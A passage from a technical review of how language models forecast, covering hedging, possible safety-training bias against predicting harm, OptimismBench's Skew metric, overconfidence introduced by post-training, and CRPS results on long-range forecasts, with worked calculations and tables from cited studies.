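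Researchers without access to such a pair can look for signs that a model has information its answer leaves out. In the swimming example, the model's reasoning gave a higher number than its final forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines the model's internal activations for information missing from its stated confidence. Either kind of gap would show that the model understates its evidence, but not which part of its training caused this. To attribute the gap to safety training, researchers would have to show that it is wider in the version with that training than in the version without it, and none of the studies of hedging above made that comparison.

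## Reluctance to predict harmful or favorable outcomes

Developers train assistants not to encourage violence or abuse. This training may also lower the probabilities that models give to violence in forecasts, because text that predicts violence and text that encourages it both describe it happening. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors*, proposed this as a reason why models that help moderators might fail to predict abuse. They distinguished predicting harm from propagating it, and thought it unclear whether trained models make that distinction. Training might also bias forecasts of favorable outcomes. If raters prefer encouraging answers, a model trained on their preferences might overstate the chance that a business succeeds or a patient recovers.

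These would be directional errors, meaning that their direction depends on what the forecast is about. Hedging moves forecasts toward 50 percent whatever the event, for example from 90 percent down to 75 and from 10 percent up to 25. Reluctance to predict harm would lower both forecasts if the question is whether a massacre will happen, and raise both if the question is whether one will be avoided. The overestimates of Kamala Harris's popularity described earlier were also directional, though they concerned a candidate rather than harm.

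Researchers detect directional error by averaging the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome (f − o). They also have to separate the outcomes by type, because opposite errors cancel. If a model gives 40 percent to 100 harmful events and 100 favorable ones, for example, forecasts that are too low for the harmful events can offset forecasts that are too high for the favorable ones.

| Events | Stated probability | Events that happened | Signed error |
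|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 40% | 50 | −10 points |
| 100 favorable | 40% | 30 | +10 points |
| All 200 | 40% | 80 | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated across the whole set, even though it understates the probability of every harm and overstates that of every benefit. These errors are also easy to miss in its Brier score, which is 0.24, compared with 0.23 for correct forecasts of 50 percent for harms and 30 percent for benefits. Platt scaling would leave the forecasts unchanged if fitted to all 200 together, but would correct both errors if fitted separately to each type of event.

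### Personal attacks in online conversations

Sicilia and Alikhani tested five instruction-tuned open models on 200 conversations between Wikipedia editors and 200 from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. They cut each conversation off at a random point and asked the models whether it would end in a personal attack. The models reasoned briefly, then answered yes or no. Bias is the average of the prediction minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a negative number means a model predicted too few attacks.

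The researchers then asked for a rating from 1 to 10 instead, and counted anything above 5 as a yes. This alone reduced the bias of the three most biased models by 0.05 to 0.09. Finally, they fitted a form of Platt scaling to the ratings from 50 conversations and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Wikipedia | Reddit | Average | Wikipedia, corrected | Reddit, corrected | Average, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
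| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.12 | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.38 | −0.15 | +0.36 | +0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.48 | −0.34 | −0.41 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2 72B | −0.46 | −0.53 | −0.49 | +0.23 | −0.15 | +0.04 |

Qwen2 hardly ever predicted an attack. The paper reports that half the conversations in each set ended in an attack, so a model that always answered no would have a bias of −0.50. Qwen2's bias of −0.53 on Reddit is impossible with that split. The published accuracy figures instead fit a Reddit set in which about 60 percent of conversations ended in an attack. The bias is very large under either split.

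The averages make the correction look better than it was. Qwen2's corrected average was +0.04 because it predicted too many attacks in Wikipedia conversations and too few in Reddit ones. Mixtral went from predicting too few attacks on Reddit to predicting one in nearly every conversation. Sicilia and Alikhani suspect that the correction overfitted its small sample. Llama 3.1 70B's errors already ran in opposite directions before the correction and nearly canceled in its average.

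Safety training is only one possible cause of the low predictions. Personal attacks are much rarer in ordinary online conversation than in these samples, and the prompt, as the paper describes it, did not indicate the difference. A model that starts from a realistic base rate would therefore predict too few attacks here even if it were not reluctant to predict them. The yes-or-no format exaggerates the effect, because a model that gives every conversation a 40 percent chance of an attack answers no every time. That would also explain why the ratings helped, and why a correction that mainly shifts the cutoff helped more.

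Sicilia and Alikhani suspected that alignment, meaning training on human preferences, caused the reluctance, but wrote that they could not address the root cause. They pointed out that the pretraining text could also be responsible, and that nobody outside the companies could inspect the training or obtain matching models without alignment. Their own results give mixed evidence that alignment is the cause. Meta had also trained the Llama models on human preferences, but those models showed little or no reluctance. On Reddit, the three reluctant models underpredicted attacks most in conversations about ethics and least in those about politics, law, culture and identity, although safety training would not be expected to matter least on those subjects.

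### OptimismBench

A test that needs no outcomes can use far more models, because nobody has to wait for events to happen. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, household tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. They asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student does not pass. If s⁺ is the answer about success and s⁻ the answer about failure, both in percent, then

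Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80 percent chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They average the Skew over all scenarios.

By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with Skews ranging from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 despite its answers about the student. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a Skew of +6.1. The direction of the Skew stayed the same when the researchers changed the prompt's level of detail, the randomness of the sampling, or whether the scenario concerned a stranger, a friend or "you". When a scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance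 rate of 25 percent, every model repeated it and the Skew was zero.

The formula has a flaw that changes what these results mean. It can be rewritten as

Skew = s⁺ + s⁻ − 100

Skew measures whether a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more or less than 100 percent, so swapping the two outcomes leaves it unchanged. In the student's case, GPT-5.4's skew was −8. It may have put passing 8 points too low, which would be pessimistic, or failing 8 points too low, which would be optimistic.

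The same algebra shows what happens to reluctance about harm. Let p be the true probability of a harmful event. Suppose a model adds y to whichever outcome a question asks about, and also shifts r from the harmful outcome to the harmless one. It then states

p + y − r for the harm, and

(1 − p) + y + r for its absence.

The sum is 1 + 2y because r cancels out. With p at 40 percent and y at 5 points, a model without reluctance gives 45 percent for the harm and 65 percent for its absence. A model that lowers its probability of harm by 10 points gives 35 and 75 percent. Both have a Skew of +10. Reluctance would change the Skew only if it affected one wording more than the other, and even then the Skew would not show which outcome the model was understating.

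Cho and Koshiyama also published the average answers of six models, from a smaller set of runs. Each model's answers imply two estimates of success, s⁺ and 100 − s⁻. The last column below averages the two, which removes y.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
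| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

The combined estimates differ by only 5 points, while the Skews differ by 21. The benchmark classes Gemini Pro 3.1 as optimistic and Sonnet 4.6 as pessimistic, yet Gemini's combined estimate of success is slightly lower. The models differ mainly in how much they inflate or deflate the probability of any outcome a question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, attributing its Skew to inflation of both answers, but they still label it optimistic.

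They explain the Claude result by saying that Sonnet 4.6 understates good outcomes while its estimates of bad ones are nearly accurate. The scenarios are invented and have no real outcomes, so "accurate" here means close to 50 percent. The explanation would be right if half of the students, shops and projects in scenarios like these succeeded. If 43 percent succeeded, Sonnet's estimates of success would be right and its estimates of failure about 8 points too low, so it would instead be reluctant to predict bad outcomes. The six-model breakdown does not include Opus 4.6, so there is even less basis for saying which outcome that model understates.

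A small side experiment on seven models suggests trained caution more strongly. Cho and Koshiyama had each model rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, how strongly it would recommend the alternative. For six of the seven, the two ratings added up to less than 100. Llama 3.3-70B's added up to about 30, which on balance amounts to advising against both. But its probabilities for success and failure added up to 113, so a model that is reluctant to give advice evidently isn't always reluctant to state probabilities.

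### Eleven models before and after post-training

OptimismBench also compares eleven base models with their post-trained versions, which is closer to the comparison that the question of cause requires.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
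| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Five falls would have a 1 in 32 chance and four rises a 1 in 16 chance if each pair were an independent coin toss, but the pairs are not independent because models in a family share much of their data and training. The results do show that post-training changed how these models answer paired questions, and that the change differed between families.

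It is unknown whether post-training made the models more or less willing to predict bad outcomes, because the Skew would be the same either way. Post-training also didn't reliably make their answers more consistent. Qwen3-14B's two answers added up to almost exactly 100 after post-training, but the sum for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 88 to 79.

The base models' scores are hard to interpret as judgments. A model that answered 33 percent to every question would have a Skew of −34, almost exactly the score of the base Llama-3.2-1B. If post-training changed that constant answer to 54 percent, the Skew would rise by about 41 points, even though neither version's answers depended on the student or shop in the question. Among the Llama models, the largest changes are in the smallest ones, which are the most likely to give constant answers.

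Many base-model answers were also unusable because base models often fail to follow a required format. The software could read only 58 to 63 percent of the answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models and 11 percent of those from Mistral-Small-24B, compared with at least 91 percent for the other base models. Cho and Koshiyama report that the Llama failures were formatting errors unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure, but the errors could still have been more common in some scenarios than in others. The Mistral pair provides very little evidence because so few of its base model's answers were readable.

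Even a clean difference would have measured the effect of post-training as a whole rather than safety training alone. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the families diverge because Qwen's training rewards truthfulness and robustness, while Llama's rewards helpfulness, which earlier research had linked to overconfidence. All of these developers include some safety training. If it had a single effect on the answers, the families should have shifted in the same direction, unless other parts of post-training outweighed it.

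### Resolved questions about war, disease and death

On questions with known outcomes, models have mostly overpredicted harm. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. On average, their probabilities were 12, 7 and 14 percentage points too high, respectively. Spiro also averaged the three models' signed errors by subject for 250 of the questions.

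| Subject | Questions | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 109 | +7 points |
| Economics | 31 | +8 points |
| Health | 40 | +12 points |
| Society | 46 | +17 points |
| Technology | 24 | +25 points |

If models avoided predicting harm, the errors for geopolitics and health should be negative, or at least clearly lower than the rest. Geopolitics has the smallest error, but the error for economics is almost as small. A question's subject is only a rough guide to whether it concerns harm, since a health question may be about a new vaccine or a death toll. Spiro also found that the models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction, so testing three models provides little more evidence than testing one. The answers to about 27 percent of the questions in the full set appeared to have been in the models' training data, which he argues would make their biases appear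 smaller.

Hedging could account for part of the excess. Most events on forecasting sites don't happen, so a model that moves every forecast toward 50 percent raises its average forecast. Wars and epidemics are also rare, so hedging would raise their forecast probabilities while reluctance to predict harm would lower them. A signed error near zero on such questions could therefore result from the two effects cancelling out.

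Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o could predict if deaths in a country's armed conflict would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level. She gave the models only the country's name and a 30-day period. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases. The published precision and recall imply that Llama predicted about 456 such rises and GPT-4o about 273.

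The totals hide errors in opposite directions. In seven countries whose conflicts get little English-language news coverage for their size, including Myanmar and Somalia, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, and it happened in 53. In Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get a lot of coverage, GPT-4o never predicted escalation and missed all five cases where it happened, including Israel in October 2023. Those misses need not reflect reluctance to predict war, because escalation happened in only 4 percent of the cases in these four countries, and a well-calibrated forecaster who had to answer yes or no without any recent news would also have said no every time. Nemkova attributes the models' errors to classifying countries instead of forecasting changes within them.

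A model can miss many disasters without being reluctant to predict them. In Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Llama 3.3-70B received 60 days of evidence on conflicts in five countries and had to predict whether deaths would rise by a set margin over the next two weeks. It predicted only 25 of 65 escalations, but its other scores imply that it predicted escalation about 115 times and was wrong in about 90 of them. The model was willing to predict escalation but had trouble telling when it would come.

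A GPT model also showed no reluctance to predict patients' deaths, a subject where caution might seem most likely. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, the model read notes on critically ill patients and predicted whether they would die in the hospital. It correctly identified about 94 percent of those who died but only about 22 percent of those who survived, so it predicted death for most of the survivors. The paper suggests that the notes may steer the model toward critical outcomes.

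These tests give little support to a general reluctance to predict harm, although the named models date from 2024 or earlier and several answered yes or no instead of giving a probability. Other tests record the size of the errors but not their direction. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's monthly forecasts of conflict deaths in Sudan were off by an average of 513 when it had no outside data, but this figure doesn't show whether it predicted too many deaths or too few. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the conflict between Iran and the United States, but its calibration score also uses the absolute distance from the outcome.

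### Risks from AI

Forecasts about the dangers of AI might be a special case, since developers have commercial and legal reasons to care about their models' answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Almost 97 percent of the requests produced a valid answer. The median estimate was 10 percent for the models and 5 percent for 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in a survey. The mean was 10.2 percent for the models and 16.2 percent for the researchers, because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

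The models' estimates of the risk are therefore higher than the researchers' by one measure and lower by the other. Neither comparison shows an error, because nobody knows the right answer. The middle 90 percent of models gave estimates from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, while the researchers' estimates ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models' figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, including published surveys, and the influence of alignment.

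One result does suggest that models understate risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), language models acting as experts estimated the quantities in a risk model of ransomware attacks. Their estimates matched those of the more conservative human experts, and the paper warns that the resulting total risk may be too low. However, the estimates were compared with human opinion rather than with observed attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as ForecastBench have not yet targeted the technical questions that matter most for AI risk, so there are few outcomes to check such estimates against.

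### Measuring reluctance directly

Prompt instructions can produce the same pattern of forecasts as reluctance. The standard prompt that Metaculus gave its own bots in a tournament in early 2026 includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This lowers the predicted probability of war for a country at peace, and of peace for a country at war. A researcher who tested only questions about countries at peace could conclude that the model avoids predicting harm.

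The paired questions of OptimismBench would be more useful if they concerned real events. A researcher could ask a model how likely a ceasefire is to break down by June and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is to hold until then. If the model gives 35 percent for a breakdown and 75 percent for the ceasefire holding, the second answer implies a 25 percent chance of breakdown. The two estimates of a breakdown average 30 percent, and in the notation used above, averaging cancels y and leaves p − r. If ceasefires with an average of 30 percent broke down 40 percent of the time, the model would be understating the probability of breakdown by 10 points.

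Hedging and base rates also affect the average, so the researcher would need a second set of events that are harmless but happen about as often, such as mergers falling through. A gap that appeared only for the harmful events would be a directional error, but attributing it to safety training would still require the matched pair of models described earlier.

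## Overconfidence introduced by post-training

On factual questions, researchers usually find that assistants are more confident than the base models they came from, which is the opposite of what we would expect if post-training mainly taught models to hedge. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an early example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and training on human feedback damage their calibration even when accuracy improves. OpenAI did not repeat the comparison for later models, and current evidence comes mostly from open models.

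### Expected calibration error

Most of these studies report the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy described earlier. If N answers fall into ranges of confidence, often ten, and range m holds n_m answers with average confidence c_m, of which a share a_m are right, then

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |a_m − c_m|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers at 60 percent and gets 26 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the error doesn't show this because it uses absolute values. The error also depends on the choice of confidence ranges. With a single range covering all 100 answers, average confidence would be 78 percent and accuracy 71 percent,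 so the error would drop to 0.07.

When a model is overconfident in every confidence range, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Readers can then add a paper's accuracy and error figures to get the model's average confidence.

### Confident errors on factual questions

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95 percent, and did not ask the models how confident they were. Each cell in the table gives the figure before and after post-training.

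| Model | Expected calibration error | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

The post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. That exaggerates the change, because they also gave two to four times as many confident answers that were right. The last column accounts for this. A calibrated model should be wrong at most 5 percent of the time at this level of confidence, a standard that every base model met and no post-trained model did.

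Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 55 to 46 percent after post-training, which contributed to its overconfidence. If the post-trained version was overconfident in every confidence range, its average confidence was about 72 percent, up from about 55. Lower accuracy would then explain more than a third of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

However, the paper's figures are inconsistent on this point. In an appendix that splits the results by question set, accuracy rises by 9 to 15 points after post-training, and the post-trained Qwen3-8B is listed with 924 confident errors instead of 1,768. In every version of the figures, calibration gets worse and confident errors become far more common, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the multiples.

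The geometric mean is also an odd measure of confidence. Suppose a name has three tokens, where the first has a probability of 50 percent and the other two are nearly certain to follow it. The model would produce that name about half the time, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities would be about 79 percent.

Some of the increase came from the chat format rather than the changed weights. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models a plain question-and-answer prompt without the usual chat markers, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 637 to 108 for Llama-3-8B, and from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B. The base models had made 63, 18 and 92. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights were the main cause, since each post-trained model still made at least four times as many confident errors as its base model. But removing the chat format eliminated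 about half of the added errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85 percent for Llama. The plain prompt printed in the appendix also omits the two worked examples that the base models saw, so the prompts weren't identical.

The most useful comparison for investigating the cause is between stages of a single model's training. Tülu 3 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published the data and weights for every stage. The last column expresses the spread of probabilities over an answer's first token as an equivalent number of equally likely choices.

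| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Equivalent choices for first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 17 |
| Preference training | 621 | 12% | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 7 |

Confident errors increased at every stage of post-training. The last stage rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, which has little to do with teaching a model to refuse. So refusal training can't be the only source of overconfidence, although it may have contributed in the earlier stages.

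### Calibration over meanings

Token probabilities depend on wording, so a model that is unsure how to phrase an answer can seem unsure of the answer itself. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by grouping answers by meaning. The researchers asked each question 50 times and counted "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as the same answer. If 35 replies meant Paris, the model's confidence was 70 percent.

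The study included more than 650 evaluations of models with up to about 70 billion parameters, on trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and these were usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the version that then had preference training.

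Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to pretraining, which minimizes log loss on real text. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, a model assigns its top answer a probability of 70 percent, but that answer is right 60 percent of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the 70 to 60 would reduce that to 0.673. Pretraining should find an improvement that simple, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains, and they offered partial arguments and experiments to show that pretraining gets close to that point. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. Preference training and reinforcement learning don't, so the argument is no reason to expect calibration after them.

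The condition that a model must know its answer in advance also implies that step-by-step reasoning will disturb calibration, because a model often can't predict where its reasoning will end. On the math problems, base models that reasoned first became underconfident, and the most common answer among the 50 replies was right more often than its share of the replies implied. Forecasting systems usually have the model reason before it gives a number, so switching to a base model would not guarantee good calibration.

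Overconfidence is easier to repair if the model is still less confident when it is wrong. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how much repeated answers agreed in meaning, and found that its AUROC fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. The post-trained models' answers agreed about as much when they were wrong as when they were right. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a slightly better AUROC of 0.599 on 790 questions. Platt scaling cut the calibration error there from 0.182 to 0.021, but the Brier score improved only from 0.285 to 0.247, barely better than always answering 50 percent.

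### How preferences become certainty

For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, the loss in direct preference optimization is

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Δ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer. It is the log odds of the preferred answer over the other in the current model, minus the same log odds in the starting model. The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Raising Δ lowers the loss however large Δ already is, so each further pass over the pair raises the odds of the preferred answer. Huang and colleagues identify this as the reason that preference training makes models overconfident about facts they never learned.

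Their proof covers a pair that always carries the same label. If raters disagree and both orderings appear in the data, the loss has a minimum, but a model at that minimum can still be nearly certain of one answer. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers and 70 percent of raters prefer the first. The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.7. With β at 0.1, Δ is about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the first answer by nearly 4,800 and raises its probability from 50 to 99.98 percent. The result is the same whether or not that answer is true.

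Training may stop well short of that point. When Huang and colleagues gave an already post-trained Mistral-7B more preference training, one pass over the data raised the number of confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,630, and eight passes raised it to 2,409. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth under the same method. The mechanism is real, but these results don't establish how much of the overconfidence in released models it causes.

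### Reward models that prefer confidence

The graders used in post-training seem to favor confidence, unlike the grader in the calculation about intelligence analysts, who would encourage hedging by punishing bold mistakes. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer from a standard test of reward models, adding a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. A reward model and a preference-trained model used in the same role consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was the one that the test marks as worse.

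Leng and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning and concluded that the ordinary method harms calibration, but their results for Llama-3-8B don't support that conclusion. They tested it on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and calibration error fell after training in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On grade-school math with reasoning, the error fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was above 98 percent before training and above 99 percent after, so the error fell only because the model got more answers right.

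Another of their training runs tests the proposed cause more directly by including a request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The same uncorrected reward model graded the replies. The ordinary run had no such requests, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect training. Calibration error was higher with the requests than in the ordinary run in 9 of 12 comparisons. On science questions answered directly, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so the scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

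This bias would affect forecasts most if developers had reward models score replies that contain probabilities without giving them the outcomes. A reward model that gives higher scores to factual answers with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10 may also give higher scores to 95 percent forecasts, though Leng and colleagues did not test forecasts.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose training methods by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. Guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer instead cost c points, guessing would pay only when

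p > c / (1 + c)

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a test awards one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and deducts three for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. They reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

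Models do respond to such incentives when trained with them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains extreme probabilities. A test that counts only right answers gives a correct answer the same point whether the model is 51 or 99 percent sure, so it neither rewards nor penalizes exaggeration. A developer who watches only accuracy won't notice when calibration worsens. Post-training with a different reward can improve calibration. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, training Qwen3 on a proper scoring rule raised its average probability close to the true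 rate of 50 percent and made it better at separating true cases from false ones.

### Forecasts of growth that stops

Overconfidence about facts does not necessarily lead to extreme forecasts. A model asked about a ceasefire might put 99 percent of its token probability on the reply "30%". In that case, post-training has made the model's answer very consistent, but the forecast is still cautious.

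In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, to predict quantities rather than yes-or-no events. One set of questions came from Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires. The researchers had AI players start a game, stopped it partway, and gave the forecasting model a written report on the state of the world. The model then predicted figures such as a civilization's treasury or population on a later turn. For other questions, they gave the model only a series of numbers, such as the daily infections in a simulated epidemic, and asked it to predict how the series would continue.

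For each quantity the model gave five percentiles. Its 90th percentile, for example, is the value it thinks the result has a 90 percent chance of staying below. Merrill and colleagues scored these answers with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the result will be z or less, and y is the actual result. The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared difference between F(z) and 1[z ≥ y] is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be z or less?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible z, and a lower total is better.

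The two scores can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose an outbreak ends with 100 cases.

| Forecast | Brier score for "more than 500 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100 cases, 50% chance of 1,000 | 0.25 | 225 |
| 60% chance of 100 cases, 40% chance of 10,000 | 0.16 | 1,584 |

The second forecast gives the right outcome a higher probability, so it has the better Brier score, but its CRPS is seven times worse because its other scenario is far from what happened.

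Merrill and colleagues found this reversal in real models when they compared each model's score with an index of its general capability. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

| Long-range forecasts | Correlation of capability with accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|
| Strategy game | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
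| Simulated steady growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from 2006 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 |

More capable models did worse when growth was accelerating before the trend broke. They did better when growth was steady before it was interrupted, and influenza showed no clear effect. The Covid-19, housing and inflation results need some caution because the researchers chose those series knowing that the trend had broken, which makes any forecaster who trusts a trend look bad. The measles data are stronger evidence because they cover 1,339 seasons chosen without regard to severity.

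The errors were in the upper tail. In the game, more capable models set better 90th percentiles than weaker models one turn ahead and worse ones seven turns ahead, while the relationship between capability and the quality of the 10th percentile hardly changed. In one forecast of prices in Brazil from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high, even though its response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices. Identifying the country in the Covid-19 data reversed the correlation, but naming the hyperinflations made no difference.

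For the four game quantities that often decline, the correlation was −0.51 under the CRPS. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same answers into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome and computed Brier scores, the correlation was +0.50. For measles, they tried nine thresholds, from low case counts to very high ones, and more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. The loss of accuracy must therefore come mostly from case counts above the highest threshold, which rarely occurred but which the models had treated as plausible. Forecasting benchmarks with only yes-or-no questions would not detect this loss.

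The more capable models scored worse because their misses were enormous, not because they were overconfident in the usual sense. They gave wider ranges, and outcomes fell below their 90th percentiles closer to 90 percent of the time. The problem resembles the confident factual errors in that the models followed a pattern despite good reason to doubt it.

### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

Merrill and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models to separate the effects of post-training and size. Each model continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 series with steady growth, ten times per series. The table shows results 210 steps ahead. The last column gives the share of series on which the post-trained model's CRPS was at least ten times the base model's.

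| Series and model | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, post-trained | At least ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemic, 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Steady growth, 70B | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Steady growth, 405B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

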